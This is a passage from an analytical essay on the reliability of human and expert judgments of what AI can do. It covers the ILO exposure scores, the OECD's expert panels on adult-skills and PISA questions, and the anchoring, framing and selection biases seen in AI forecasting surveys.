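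The International Labour Organization's index comes closer to a direct comparison of raters. For *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), 1,640 people employed in Poland scored how far generative AI could automate tasks from their broad occupational group. Each of the 2,861 tasks received about 20 ratings. Specialists in labour markets then reviewed 608 of the tasks. The specialists consistently scored manual tasks lower than the workers had. For one welding task, the workers' average was 0.43 out of 1 and the specialists' was 0.05. The specialists scored some clerical and professional tasks lower and others higher. For estimating a household budget, they raised the score from 0.37 to 0.64.

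The workers' score for welding is hard to defend, since a program that generates text and images cannot weld. But these workers were not quite insiders, because respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs for 91.5 percent of the tasks, and half of them had never used generative AI. The specialists saw the workers' average before giving their own score, so the two sets of scores are not independent, and the gaps might otherwise have been wider.

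German tax advisers and outside assessors agree quite well on how to rank jobs in the tax business by how much of the work could be automated. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) collected the advisers' estimates of the share of core tasks that could be automated in four occupations. Like assessments from Germany's Institute for Employment Research, the advisers put tax clerks first and certified tax assistants second, with auditors and tax advisers less exposed. Agreement on the order doesn't show whether either group's percentages are accurate.

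### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that a yes-or-no label has a right answer and that two raters each find it with probability a, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × P(agree) − 1)) / 2

With 80 percent agreement, each rater's estimated accuracy, a, is (1 + √0.6) / 2, or about 89 percent. This estimate is encouraging and doesn't require testing any AI, but it depends on strong assumptions.

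The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign before the root, which puts accuracy at 11 percent. This is because two raters who are each right 11 percent of the time agree as often as two who are each right 89 percent of the time. Common sense is usually enough to reject the lower figure, but the agreement rate alone is not.

When a label is rare, most uses of it can be wrong even if raters are 89 percent accurate. Suppose the humans and GPT-4 had each been 89 percent accurate about direct exposure, on exposed and unexposed tasks alike. If t is the true share of exposed tasks, the share labelled as exposed would be 0.89t + 0.11(1 − t). Setting this to the observed 14 or 15 percent gives a t of about 5 percent or less. Roughly seven in ten of the "directly exposed" labels would then be wrong.

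The most fragile assumption is independence. Suppose instead that both raters make the same mistake on a share s of the tasks and err independently on the rest, where each is right with probability a. Then

P(agree) = s + (1 − s)(a² + (1 − a)²)

accuracy = (1 − s)a

If agreement stays at 80 percent, accuracy is 89 percent with no shared error, 79 percent with a shared error rate of 10 percent, and 68 percent with a shared error rate of 20 percent.

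Disagreement is more informative than agreement because only disagreement sets a minimum on the raters' combined error rate. This minimum holds whether or not their errors are independent. When two raters give different yes-or-no labels, one of them is wrong. If they differ on 20 percent of tasks, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percent, so their average accuracy cannot be above 90 percent.

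The raters in the studies above may well not have been independent of one another. The contractors who labelled activities for Eloundou and colleagues had all learned about language models by reviewing output from one company's models, and GPT-4's instructions had been tuned to bring its labels closer to human ones. AI experts may also share a general optimism about the technology, as the review *AI and jobs* (2025) points out.

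In Duckworth and colleagues' survey, the combined expert label for "position construction forms or molds" was 4, completely automatable with the technology of the time, which was probably too high. They suggest that the label may have been unreasonable, because the work is simple in theory but site conditions make it complex in practice. Their method of combining answers would not have corrected the error. It estimates each expert's reliability from how well that expert's answers fit with the others', so an expert who knew building sites and answered 1 would have been given less weight.

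## The OECD studies of experts judging test questions

Most of the raters described so far judged each task once, from a short description rather than a version of the task that an AI system could attempt. In 2016 and again in 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its test of adults' skills. The questions were the same both times and have correct answers, so anyone with access to the questions can compare the judgments over time and check them against an AI system's answers.

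### One test, judged twice

The Survey of Adult Skills, often called PIAAC after the programme that runs it, tested about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 between 2011 and 2018. Its 57 literacy questions use texts such as job postings, emails and newspaper articles, and its 56 numeracy questions involve budgets, charts, maps and tables. The questions range in difficulty from below level 1 to level 5. Someone who scores in the middle of a level answers about two thirds of that level's questions correctly.

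In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and judged whether AI could answer each test question, choosing yes, maybe or no. Six of them returned in December 2021 and joined five new experts for an online survey, followed by a four-hour discussion. This time the choices were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*. The percentages express an expert's confidence that AI can answer the question, so 25 percent means that it probably cannot, not that it would succeed one time in four.

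The instructions specified several details that most feasibility labels leave open. Experts had to consider techniques already covered in the research literature and imagine a team spending up to one year and USD 1 million adapting them to the test. They also had to imagine one system answering all the literacy questions and another answering all the numeracy questions.

To score AI, the OECD counted ratings of 0 and 25 percent as no and ratings of 75 and 100 percent as yes, and left out "maybe" and "don't know". AI's score was the share of questions on which most of the remaining ratings were yes, ignoring ties. Experts could change their ratings after the discussion, as in a Delphi panel, but none of the 11 did.

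### Literacy rose and numeracy fell

By this measure, AI's literacy score rose from 55 percent in 2016 to 80 percent in 2021, according to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. On the hardest questions, at level 4 and above, it rose from 20 to 70 percent. These gains are consistent with the introduction of large pretrained language models such as GPT and BERT in 2018.

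Over the same period, the numeracy score fell by 14 points, to 66 percent, and by 35 points on the hardest questions. AI did not get worse at mathematics in those five years, and the OECD calls the decline "implausible" in *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*.

The 2021 numeracy score includes the judgments of four specialists in mathematical reasoning, whom the OECD added in September 2022 because the first 11 experts had disagreed so much. Adding them did not resolve the disagreement. *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that at least two thirds of the experts with a definite opinion gave the same answer on 48 of the 57 literacy questions but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. On an average numeracy question, the larger side had 62 percent of the votes.

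Coin tosses would produce nearly the same figure. If an odd number n of experts each toss a coin, the expected share on the larger side is

1/2 + C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ

If 13 experts, roughly the number who gave a definite answer to each numeracy question, had tossed coins instead, the larger side would have averaged 61 percent. In literacy, the larger side averaged 78 percent, compared with about 64 percent for coin tosses by nine experts.

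Five of the numeracy experts had averages between 0 and 20 percent across the whole test, and four had averages between 80 and 100 percent. Each group was fairly consistent, which suggests the experts were not guessing. But because the groups were nearly equal in size, a single vote often decided whether AI "could" answer a question.

### The six experts who returned

The OECD also recalculated the scores using only the six experts who took part both times.

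| Share of questions AI can answer, by majority vote | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, all experts | 55% | 80% |
| Literacy, six returning experts | 48% | 85% |
| Numeracy, all experts | about 80% | 66% |
| Numeracy, six returning experts | about 59% | about 86% |

The numeracy figure for the returning experts rose by about 27 points, while the figure for the full groups fell by 14. The returning experts' figures are approximate because they combine the OECD's results for each level in proportion to the number of questions. The fall therefore came from the change of raters. The five experts who left after 2016 must have been more optimistic about numeracy than the six who stayed, and the nine who joined must have been more pessimistic.

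Four of the six raised their own average numeracy rating. Ken Forbus, for example, went from 51 to 98 percent, and Ernest Davis from 19 to 48. Jerry Hobbs barely changed, going from 98 to 95. Vasile Rus dropped from 70 to 2 percent. Rus explained that in 2021 he had assumed a more general system than before, so the drop does not mean he thought the technology had got worse.

That one change of interpretation had a large effect on the mean of the six experts' averages, which rose from 58 to 67 percent but would have risen from 56 to 80 without Rus. A majority vote reduces the effect of an extreme rating by counting it as only one vote, but this helps little when the two camps are almost equal in size, as they were in the full group.

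The returning experts' ratings are more believable evidence of the direction of change, but their 86 percent figure may still be inaccurate. There were also only six of these experts. Even for literacy, where five of the six raised their averages, the OECD reports a p-value of 0.05 that appears to come from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.10.

### A salesperson's mileage claim

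One question that the experts discussed shows how the two camps formed. It presents a logbook of the miles a salesperson has driven on work trips and asks how much the company should reimburse her for the last one:

reimbursement = miles × rate per mile + fixed daily amount

For example, using invented figures, 200 miles at 50 cents a mile plus 40 dollars for the day would come to 140 dollars. The question is at level 2, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right numbers in the table.

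According to the OECD, the experts who gave the question high ratings argued that developers could train a general question-answering system further on enough similar tables. Those who gave it low ratings accepted that this might work for the single question but doubted that one system could answer it and all the other numeracy questions.

The two groups mostly agreed about AI. In the wider discussion, both seemed to accept that a collection of narrow programs could solve the test and that a system with general mathematical ability could not yet be built. They gave opposite labels because one group was rating the mileage question and the other the whole test.

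The instructions favour the second group, since they specified one system for all the numeracy questions. But some of the pessimists wanted more than that, a system that could reason about mathematics as people do and handle similar questions from outside the test. One optimist proposed a design between the two readings, in which a classifier identifies the type of question and passes it to a program trained for that type. The experts thought such a system was possible with enough training data, though small changes to the questions would easily break it. It would arguably count as one system, but the instructions did not specify whether it would.

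### Disagreement about AI or about the question

The OECD tried to remove this ambiguity before the four mathematics specialists gave their ratings. It gave them a fuller description of the skills in the test, with nine example questions, and required each to describe a system that could handle the whole test. It also replaced the USD 1 million limit with the budget of a major commercial AI project.

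The standard deviation of the experts' averages fell from 35.1 points among the first 11 experts to 24.0 among the four specialists, so the variance fell by about half. But the specialists were different people, there were only four of them, and the budget had also changed, so the drop doesn't show that half the disagreement had been about the question.

The specialists' remaining disagreement was partly about what date the ratings should apply to, so experts with similar expectations again gave different ratings. Three gave middling to high ratings because they expected AI to be able to solve the test within the year allowed for adaptation. The fourth gave low ratings based on the techniques that already existed, but agreed that AI would probably be able to solve the test within a year.

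Some disagreements were about AI itself. One literacy question shows two bar charts ranking ten countries and asks which two countries have values within a certain range. The optimists thought a team could train a system on similar charts within the year and the USD 1 million budget. Some pessimists thought a system that could handle charts, images and text together needed breakthroughs that the budget would not pay for. A team could have settled at least part of this disagreement by trying to build the system.

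Most of the experts' disagreement over numeracy seems to have come from how they interpreted the question rather than from their views of AI. The exact share is unknown because the OECD did not have the same experts rate the same questions under both interpretations, which would have been an easy way to separate the two causes. The result is worrying for labels based on O\*NET, whose one-line task statements leave far more open to interpretation than a complete test question with a budget and a deadline.

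### School science questions

In 2022, the OECD repeated the exercise with 20 published science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from its regular group rated them first. The OECD then contacted 189 other computer scientists, and 33 completed the survey without discussing it with each other. The table shows each group's average confidence that AI could answer the questions, as reported in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023).

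| Difficulty | 12 regular experts | 33 new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
| Hard (levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded that recruiting the larger group was not worth the trouble and cost. Both groups ranked the questions in the same order, though the new experts were consistently less confident, by up to 11 points.

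For 16 of the questions, the OECD could compare the experts' ratings with the answers of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 answered 12 correctly. The experts' average confidence was above 50 percent for 11 of those 12 and for 2 of the 4 it got wrong. If a rating above 50 percent counts as a yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions.

The OECD takes this as evidence that experts "can correctly assess" current AI. That is rather generous, since a rater who said yes to every question would have been right on 12 of the 16. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.45. This suggests that the experts knew something about which questions were harder for AI, but 16 questions are too few to say how much.

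The comparison is also uneven, because the experts were rating a system that developers had specially adapted to the test, and GPT-3.5 had no such adaptation. When GPT-3.5 failed a question that the experts said AI could answer, the experts may still have been right. It correctly answered only one question that they said AI could not, which shows they were wrong about that one, and their average on it was 47 percent.

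The OECD also gave GPT models PISA questions in reading, science and mathematics. GPT-3.5 solved 73 percent in reading and 66 percent in science, and GPT-4 solved 85 and 84 percent, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. Both models did better than the average student in these two subjects. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 solved 35 percent and GPT-4 solved 40 percent, compared with 51 percent for students, according to *Putting AI to the test* (2023).

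The mathematics results do not refute the experts' estimate of 66 percent for adult numeracy, because the questions differ and nobody had adapted the models to them. But they give little support to the experts who rated nearly every numeracy question as feasible for AI in 2021. Science scores rose 18 points from one model to the next, which shows how quickly a correct judgment that AI cannot answer a question can become outdated.

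### Tasks from vocational exams

Test questions are very different from the work in most jobs, so the OECD also asked experts about practical tasks from German and American exams that certify workers. In July 2022, 12 experts rated 13 tasks from six occupations, including nursing, metalwork and cosmetology. Their average confidence that AI or a robot could do the whole task ranged from 10 to 92 percent, Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. At least seven of the 12 gave the same answer on nine tasks, saying yes to four and no to five. Neither answer had a majority on the other four.

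The experts had trouble picturing the work. One task was to make a three-dimensional computer model of an object, but the description didn't specify whether the object was a cup or a car. Some searched the internet to find out what a task involved, and several wanted videos or someone who knew the job to answer questions. Even robotics specialists found it hard to match the demands of unfamiliar trades to what robots can do.

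Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. Chemical waving of hair, described in detail, averaged 19 percent, while a manicure, described briefly, averaged 35 percent. Short descriptions may make a task look easier than it is by leaving out the hard parts. But as Kalamova points out, the manicure may simply be easier, since it raises fewer safety concerns and needs less dexterity. The OECD could have tested whether brevity raises ratings by giving different experts long and short descriptions of the same task. If it does, O\*NET's one-line statements would tend to make exposure scores too high.

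Experts found it helpful to have each task broken down into steps. For example, most thought AI could retrieve dental terminology or check grammar and spelling, but few thought it could communicate with patients. They also warned that a system able to do every step might still fail at the whole task, because errors accumulate. If a system completes each step of a ten-step task correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all ten correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

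In September 2022, the OECD tried a different approach with nine of the tasks. It asked experts to rate AI on the capabilities each task required, such as mobility or understanding language, instead of asking whether AI could do the task. The experts then rated how much of each capability a human would need. The capabilities came from a list of 18 by the consulting firm McKinsey, each with three levels. Roughly speaking, AI would be able to do a task if its levels matched or exceeded those a human would need.

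This did not work well. The experts found the categories vague and the levels confusing, and some were unsure whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability on that task. For some tasks, the results suggested a different conclusion from those of the first study.

### Whether AI solved the adult test by 2026

In 2016, three of the experts also forecast how AI would do on the adult test in 2026. They expected it to answer 80 percent of the hardest literacy questions but only 40 percent of the hardest numeracy questions. The 2021 group was far more optimistic. For every literacy and numeracy question, a majority expected AI to succeed by 2026, and the four mathematics specialists expected it to solve the whole numeracy test.

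Because of the majority rule, a forecast of 100 percent may overstate the experts' confidence. If all 11 had been 75 percent confident that AI could answer each of the 57 literacy questions, every question would count as a yes and the score would be 100 percent, although that level of confidence implies only about 43 correct answers.

No recent AI system's results on the full adult test appear to be public, so the forecast can't be checked directly. In its report on the 2023 round of the survey, *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies*, the OECD still relied on the experts' estimate of 80 percent for literacy and expected language models to solve all the tasks "within a few years".

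Indirect evidence suggests that the forecast was right or nearly right. Current models should have little difficulty with the arithmetic or with finding information in a newspaper article. Their performance on questions with pictures is less certain. The lowest-rated question in the 2016 study asked people to count packaged bottles in an image. This is easy for most adults, but the packaging made many of the bottles hard for a machine to recognise. Counting objects in pictures was still a relative weakness of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested ten years later, although the best ones rarely gave a wrong answer.

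The 2016 forecast for the hardest numeracy questions looks much too low. By 2021, the six returning experts, including all three forecasters, already thought AI could answer 60 percent of those questions. The OECD could check both forecasts by giving all 113 questions to a current model several times.

### From votes to capability scales

The OECD stopped relying on expert ratings alone because the experts disagreed and the ratings were costly. It kept experts to choose and interpret direct tests of AI and to judge abilities that no good test covers. The AI capability indicators it released in 2025 combine formal tests, benchmark results, expert judgment and peer review, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*.

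The indicators place AI on a five-level scale in each of nine domains, including language, problem-solving, vision and manipulation. Level 1 covers tasks that AI has clearly solved, and level 5 means that AI matches human performance in real-world conditions. The 2025 release put large language models such as GPT-4o at level 3 for language. They handled meaning well and worked with more than text, but they still made things up and had limited ability to learn during use.

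*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) extends these levels to occupations. It calculates an "AI Capability Gap" between the capabilities an occupation requires and those AI has, where a smaller gap means higher potential exposure. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work. Like other exposure scores, the measure does not predict automation or job losses, as Digital Watch notes in *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

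This approach has an advantage over asking 11 people to vote. When a new model comes out, the OECD can update a domain from test results, and the update carries through to every occupation that uses the domain. But people still have to judge which test results justify a level 3 and what level an occupation needs. Those decisions resemble the ones that confused the experts in September 2022, although the new scales have five levels instead of three, as those experts had recommended.

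An error in a level could also affect many occupations at once. If the OECD rated AI's language ability one level too low, every occupation that needs more language ability than that rating would appear further from AI's reach than it is. A mistaken label on one O\*NET task would affect only the occupations that include that task.

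## Anchoring, framing and other shared errors of judgment

The OECD's experts openly disagreed about numeracy, so their majority vote was clearly not a settled answer. When raters all make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it. They may have seen the same number before answering, read the same slanted wording or lacked the same knowledge, or they may have joined the panel because they already held similar views of AI.

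### How an irrelevant number moves an estimate

Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgment toward a number or example seen earlier. In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65. The irrelevant number moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36 percent of the 55-point distance between the anchors. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

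The same paper describes students who had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320, so averaging them would hardly have helped.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) argued instead that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. For example, people who are asked whether AI can do more or less than 80 percent of a tax preparer's work might first think of the parts AI does well. Frederick and Mochon (2012) suggested that an anchor can change how people use the answer scale without changing what they believe. People may also take the anchor as a hint, which is sensible if whoever supplied it knows something about the subject.

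The basic anchoring effect replicates very well. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples and found large effects on all four. But the evidence is much weaker for numbers that people see but don't have to compare with anything. Shanks and colleagues (2020) put such numbers on consumer products and found effects close to zero.

Expertise only partly protects against anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house and value it, and varied the asking price they were shown. By Kahneman's later calculation, the agents' valuations moved by 41 percent of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48 percent for business students. In a study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 proposed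 about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 about eight. Both studies were small. Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013) found that anchors had less effect on people who knew more about the topic. An AI researcher labelling a tax preparer's tasks has that protection when judging what AI can do, but not when judging what the tasks involve.

### Where an anchor could enter a feasibility label

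No published experiment appears to have tested how different anchors affect human raters' labels of what AI can do. The evidence comes from language models, forecasts about AI and other fields.

Worked examples in a rubric may anchor raters' judgments. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels changed with whether the prompt included particular examples, how it was ordered and how detailed it was. They gave their human raters a slightly different rubric, partly to avoid influencing them too much, but did not report testing whether similar changes affected the human labels.

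Two experiments tested how examples affect people's answers, although neither concerned feasibility. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. These included a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys of AI researchers. These respondents also had to answer in the form "1 in X", so the examples may not have caused the whole difference. In the other experiment, Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents an extra example of AI safety research before asking how much priority such research deserved, and the answers did not change.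 Sample scores may therefore bias answers more than sample tasks do, though two experiments on other questions are weak evidence.

The order of tasks may also act as an anchor. A rater who has just labelled ten clerical tasks as feasible may be quicker to say yes to an eleventh, or may judge it more harshly by comparison. This is an inference from other fields, but it is easy to take the precaution of showing each rater the tasks in a different random order. The error then differs between raters, so averaging can reduce it.

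Raters may also judge AI by the system they used last. The contractors in the 2023 study probably had OpenAI's models in mind. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and researchers' average forecast of when AI would outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier in the second survey. Some of that shift may be an overreaction to a striking product rather than a reasonable response to new evidence. An experimenter could separate the two by randomly assigning raters to use a weak or a strong system just before labelling, and telling both groups the same facts about the best system.

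An earlier published score could have the same effect. The International Labour Organization's specialists saw the workers' average before scoring a task, and no comparison group scored the tasks without it. A comment on titotal's *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* raises a related concern about an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Panel members chose which of three scenarios best matched their expectations, and the commenter thought that even the "slow progress" scenario assumed very fast progress. If so, it could have pushed the answers towards faster progress, but the commenter did not test this.

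### Confirming a label that a machine suggested

Showing raters a suggested label comes closest to the original anchoring experiment, because they have to compare their own judgment with it. To save time, many organisations have a language model label everything first, then have people confirm or correct its labels.

Gray, Savelka and colleagues, in *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), compared how law students labelled court opinions about drug searches of cars with and without suggestions from GPT models. Two students read each sentence and marked whether it described one of 18 facts relevant to police suspicion, such as nervous behaviour or an unusual travel plan. They saw suggestions from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 for 50 opinions and none for another 50. A legal expert, working without suggestions, labelled a sample from both sets.

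The students matched the expert on 91.3 percent of sentences without GPT-4's suggestions and 90.1 percent with them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.57 without suggestions and 0.56 to 0.57 with them. With suggestions, the students agreed somewhat more with the expert about which facts appeared anywhere in an opinion (79 percent overlap, up from 73). They reported working faster, especially at the start, but nobody timed them.

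Gray and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely too heavily on the suggestions, since that would have produced almost perfect agreement with the models. But the students could have fallen short of that agreement and still accepted a suggestion whenever they were unsure, and another comparison in the study hints that they may have. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 86 percent of sentences, while the expert agreed with it on only 80 percent. If these figures describe the same sentences, the students shared GPT-4's wrong label on at least 6 percent of them. The students differed from the expert on only about 10 percent, so at least roughly three in five of their errors were also GPT-4's.

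Some of those sentences might have misled the students anyway. The two sets contained different opinions, the expert labelled only some of them, and the study does not report how often the students agreed with each other. Its results are compatible with anchoring but do not prove it.

A larger experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), found a clearer effect. The researchers gave about 400 crowd workers subjective labelling tasks, with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions strongly changed which labels workers chose but did not make them work faster. Language models also appeared more accurate when the researchers scored them against the assisted labels. Models could likewise appear better at labelling task feasibility than they are if researchers scored them against labels that a model had suggested.

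A simple model shows how agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose that two raters each accept a suggested yes-or-no label without thought on a share q of tasks, chosen independently. On the rest they judge for themselves and are right with probability a. The suggestion is right with probability m. Then

accuracy = qm + (1 − q)a

agreement = q² + 2q(1 − q)[am + (1 − a)(1 − m)] + (1 − q)²[a² + (1 − a)²]

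The q² term covers the tasks where both raters accept the suggestion, so they agree even if it is wrong. The table assumes that each rater is right 80 percent of the time when working alone and accepts half of the suggestions.

| | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 80% | 68% |
| Suggestions that are 80% accurate | 80% | 76% |
| Suggestions that are 70% accurate | 75% | 73% |

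In the last row, agreement rises by five points while accuracy falls by five. Estimating accuracy from agreement, assuming the raters erred independently, would give 84 percent when the actual figure is 75. An organiser can check for this effect by hiding the suggestions on a random subset of tasks, or by planting some wrong suggestions and counting how many the raters accept.

### The same forecast in four wordings

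A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently because it is worded differently. Unlike anchoring, it doesn't need a number or an example. The best evidence on AI comes from the AI Impacts surveys, whose organisers randomly assigned wordings to researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

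Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening ("fixed probabilities"). The others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or, usually, 50 years ("fixed years"). If a person's beliefs were consistent, their answers to either version would imply the same forecast. But in 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away.

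The gap between the two wordings seems to depend on the event. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked some respondents when a job would have an even chance of being fully automated, and others how likely that was within a given number of years. For truck drivers, the median answers agreed, at 10 years for an even chance and 50 percent within 10 years. For the job of AI researcher, the first group's median was 50 years, but the second group's median was only a 10 percent chance within 50 years.

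Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found no clear guidance in earlier research on which wording is more accurate, so they averaged the answers to the two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found the effect again in a separate 2019 survey but did not determine its cause. Researchers who had also answered in 2016 did not significantly change their forecasts, though their answers could still depend on the wording.

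The other comparison shows a larger effect. Most respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table shows when the average forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
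|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. An occupation might be more than its listed tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap.

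Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science. This difference can't plausibly account for much of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all tasks within 40 years and a 10 percent chance that it could do all occupations within 50. For one person to hold both views consistently, the chance p that science escapes disruption would have to satisfy 0.5p ≤ 0.1, so the chance of a major disruption would have to be at least 80 percent.

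A more plausible cause is that respondents asked about all occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of a job they expected to be among the last. In 2016 the median respondent gave that last job an even chance of being automated within 100 years, and all occupations an even chance within 90. People may have anchored on the date they had just given, so the comparison does not fully separate framing from anchoring. But thinking about the hardest job is also a sensible way to answer the question, and those asked about "every task" may not have thought of the hardest task. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed, despite the instructions, that the question required AI to be adopted. Asking about all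 tasks after the same questions about individual jobs would show how much those earlier questions matter.

Readers of the survey usually see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the preprint. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. He recommends pooling the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. A pooled forecast would prevent people from quoting only one of the two results, but weighting the questions equally is arbitrary, and the average of two inconsistent answers may be no closer to the truth than either.

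In its FAQ, AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across wordings and says it uses several wordings for that reason. It also argues that policy has to rest on some guess about the future, and that informed guesses are better than unstated ones. Grace and colleagues concede that, because wording affects answers so much, even the averaged answer to any one question may not be an accurate guide. Their defence is stronger for changes in the forecasts over time than for the forecast dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same between surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ.

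Experts who label what today's AI can do are not asked for a year, so the first framing effect does not apply directly. The second might, since Frey and Osborne's raters labelled whole occupations while later studies labelled tasks. If experts are more cautious about occupations than about tasks, as these surveys suggest, that could explain part of the difference between such studies.

### Knowing AI but not the job, and the reverse

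Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and health care (56). In 2016, the median respondent had predicted that AI research would be automated 10 years later than every task, even though "every task" must include AI research.

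AI researchers may know how hard their own work is but miss the difficulties in other jobs. They may also overrate their own work, or regard AI research as the last step because automating it would speed up all the others. If the first explanation is right, they would tend to overestimate what AI can do when labeling unfamiliar jobs. Eloundou and colleagues accept that good labels require people who do the job or know it in depth, and call this an important area for future work.

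Workers, by contrast, know the job but know less about what AI can do, which may explain why those in the International Labour Organization's study scored welding so high. A worker who has tried only an old chatbot could just as easily score a task too low.

Averaging the scores of AI experts and workers helps if their errors point in opposite directions. If AI experts score a task 20 points too high and workers score it 10 points too low, the average is only 5 points too high. But if both groups score it too high, the average will be too high as well. It seems better to give raters the knowledge they lack before they answer, for instance by having tax preparers use a current system on real returns and AI experts watch a preparer interview a client.

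### Who becomes an expert and who answers

People who expect AI to succeed are presumably more likely to study it, build it and accept invitations to discuss it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may therefore over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

The direct evidence that enthusiasts are more optimistic is mixed. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, compared several groups. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, who probably included many enthusiasts, gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level AI, while a group of the most-cited AI authors gave 2050. But the groups' mean dates were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072, so the conference participants look more optimistic by the median but not by the mean.

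Interest in AI without expertise may affect forecasts more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey by Toby Walsh in which the median date was 2065 for robotics experts, 2061 for AI experts and 2039 for readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. Those readers had chosen to read about an impressive AI system and knew less about the field, so either could explain their earlier date.

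Selection happens again when people decide whether to answer. Only 15 percent of those invited in 2023 took the AI Impacts survey. The organisers offered payment, kept the invitation vague and compared respondents with people who had not replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84 percent. The latter group expected human-level AI sooner, so fuller participation from them would probably have moved the forecast slightly earlier. Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract people already preoccupied with the question. These checks are reassuring about who replied, but they cannot correct for selection into the field itself.

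The choice of members can skew a small panel more easily than a survey of thousands. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The medians for samples of machine-learning, AI and robotics experts were 2057, 2061 and 2065, a spread of only eight years. An organiser who balanced a panel of 11 by research field but recruited everyone from one region could miss the larger difference between regions.

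Raters can also have a stake in the answer. Three of the four people who wrote *GPTs are GPTs* worked at OpenAI or were affiliated with it, and they labelled many of the tasks themselves. This does not show that their labels were too high, and the instruction to choose "no exposure" when in doubt would have lowered them.

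## Delphi panels

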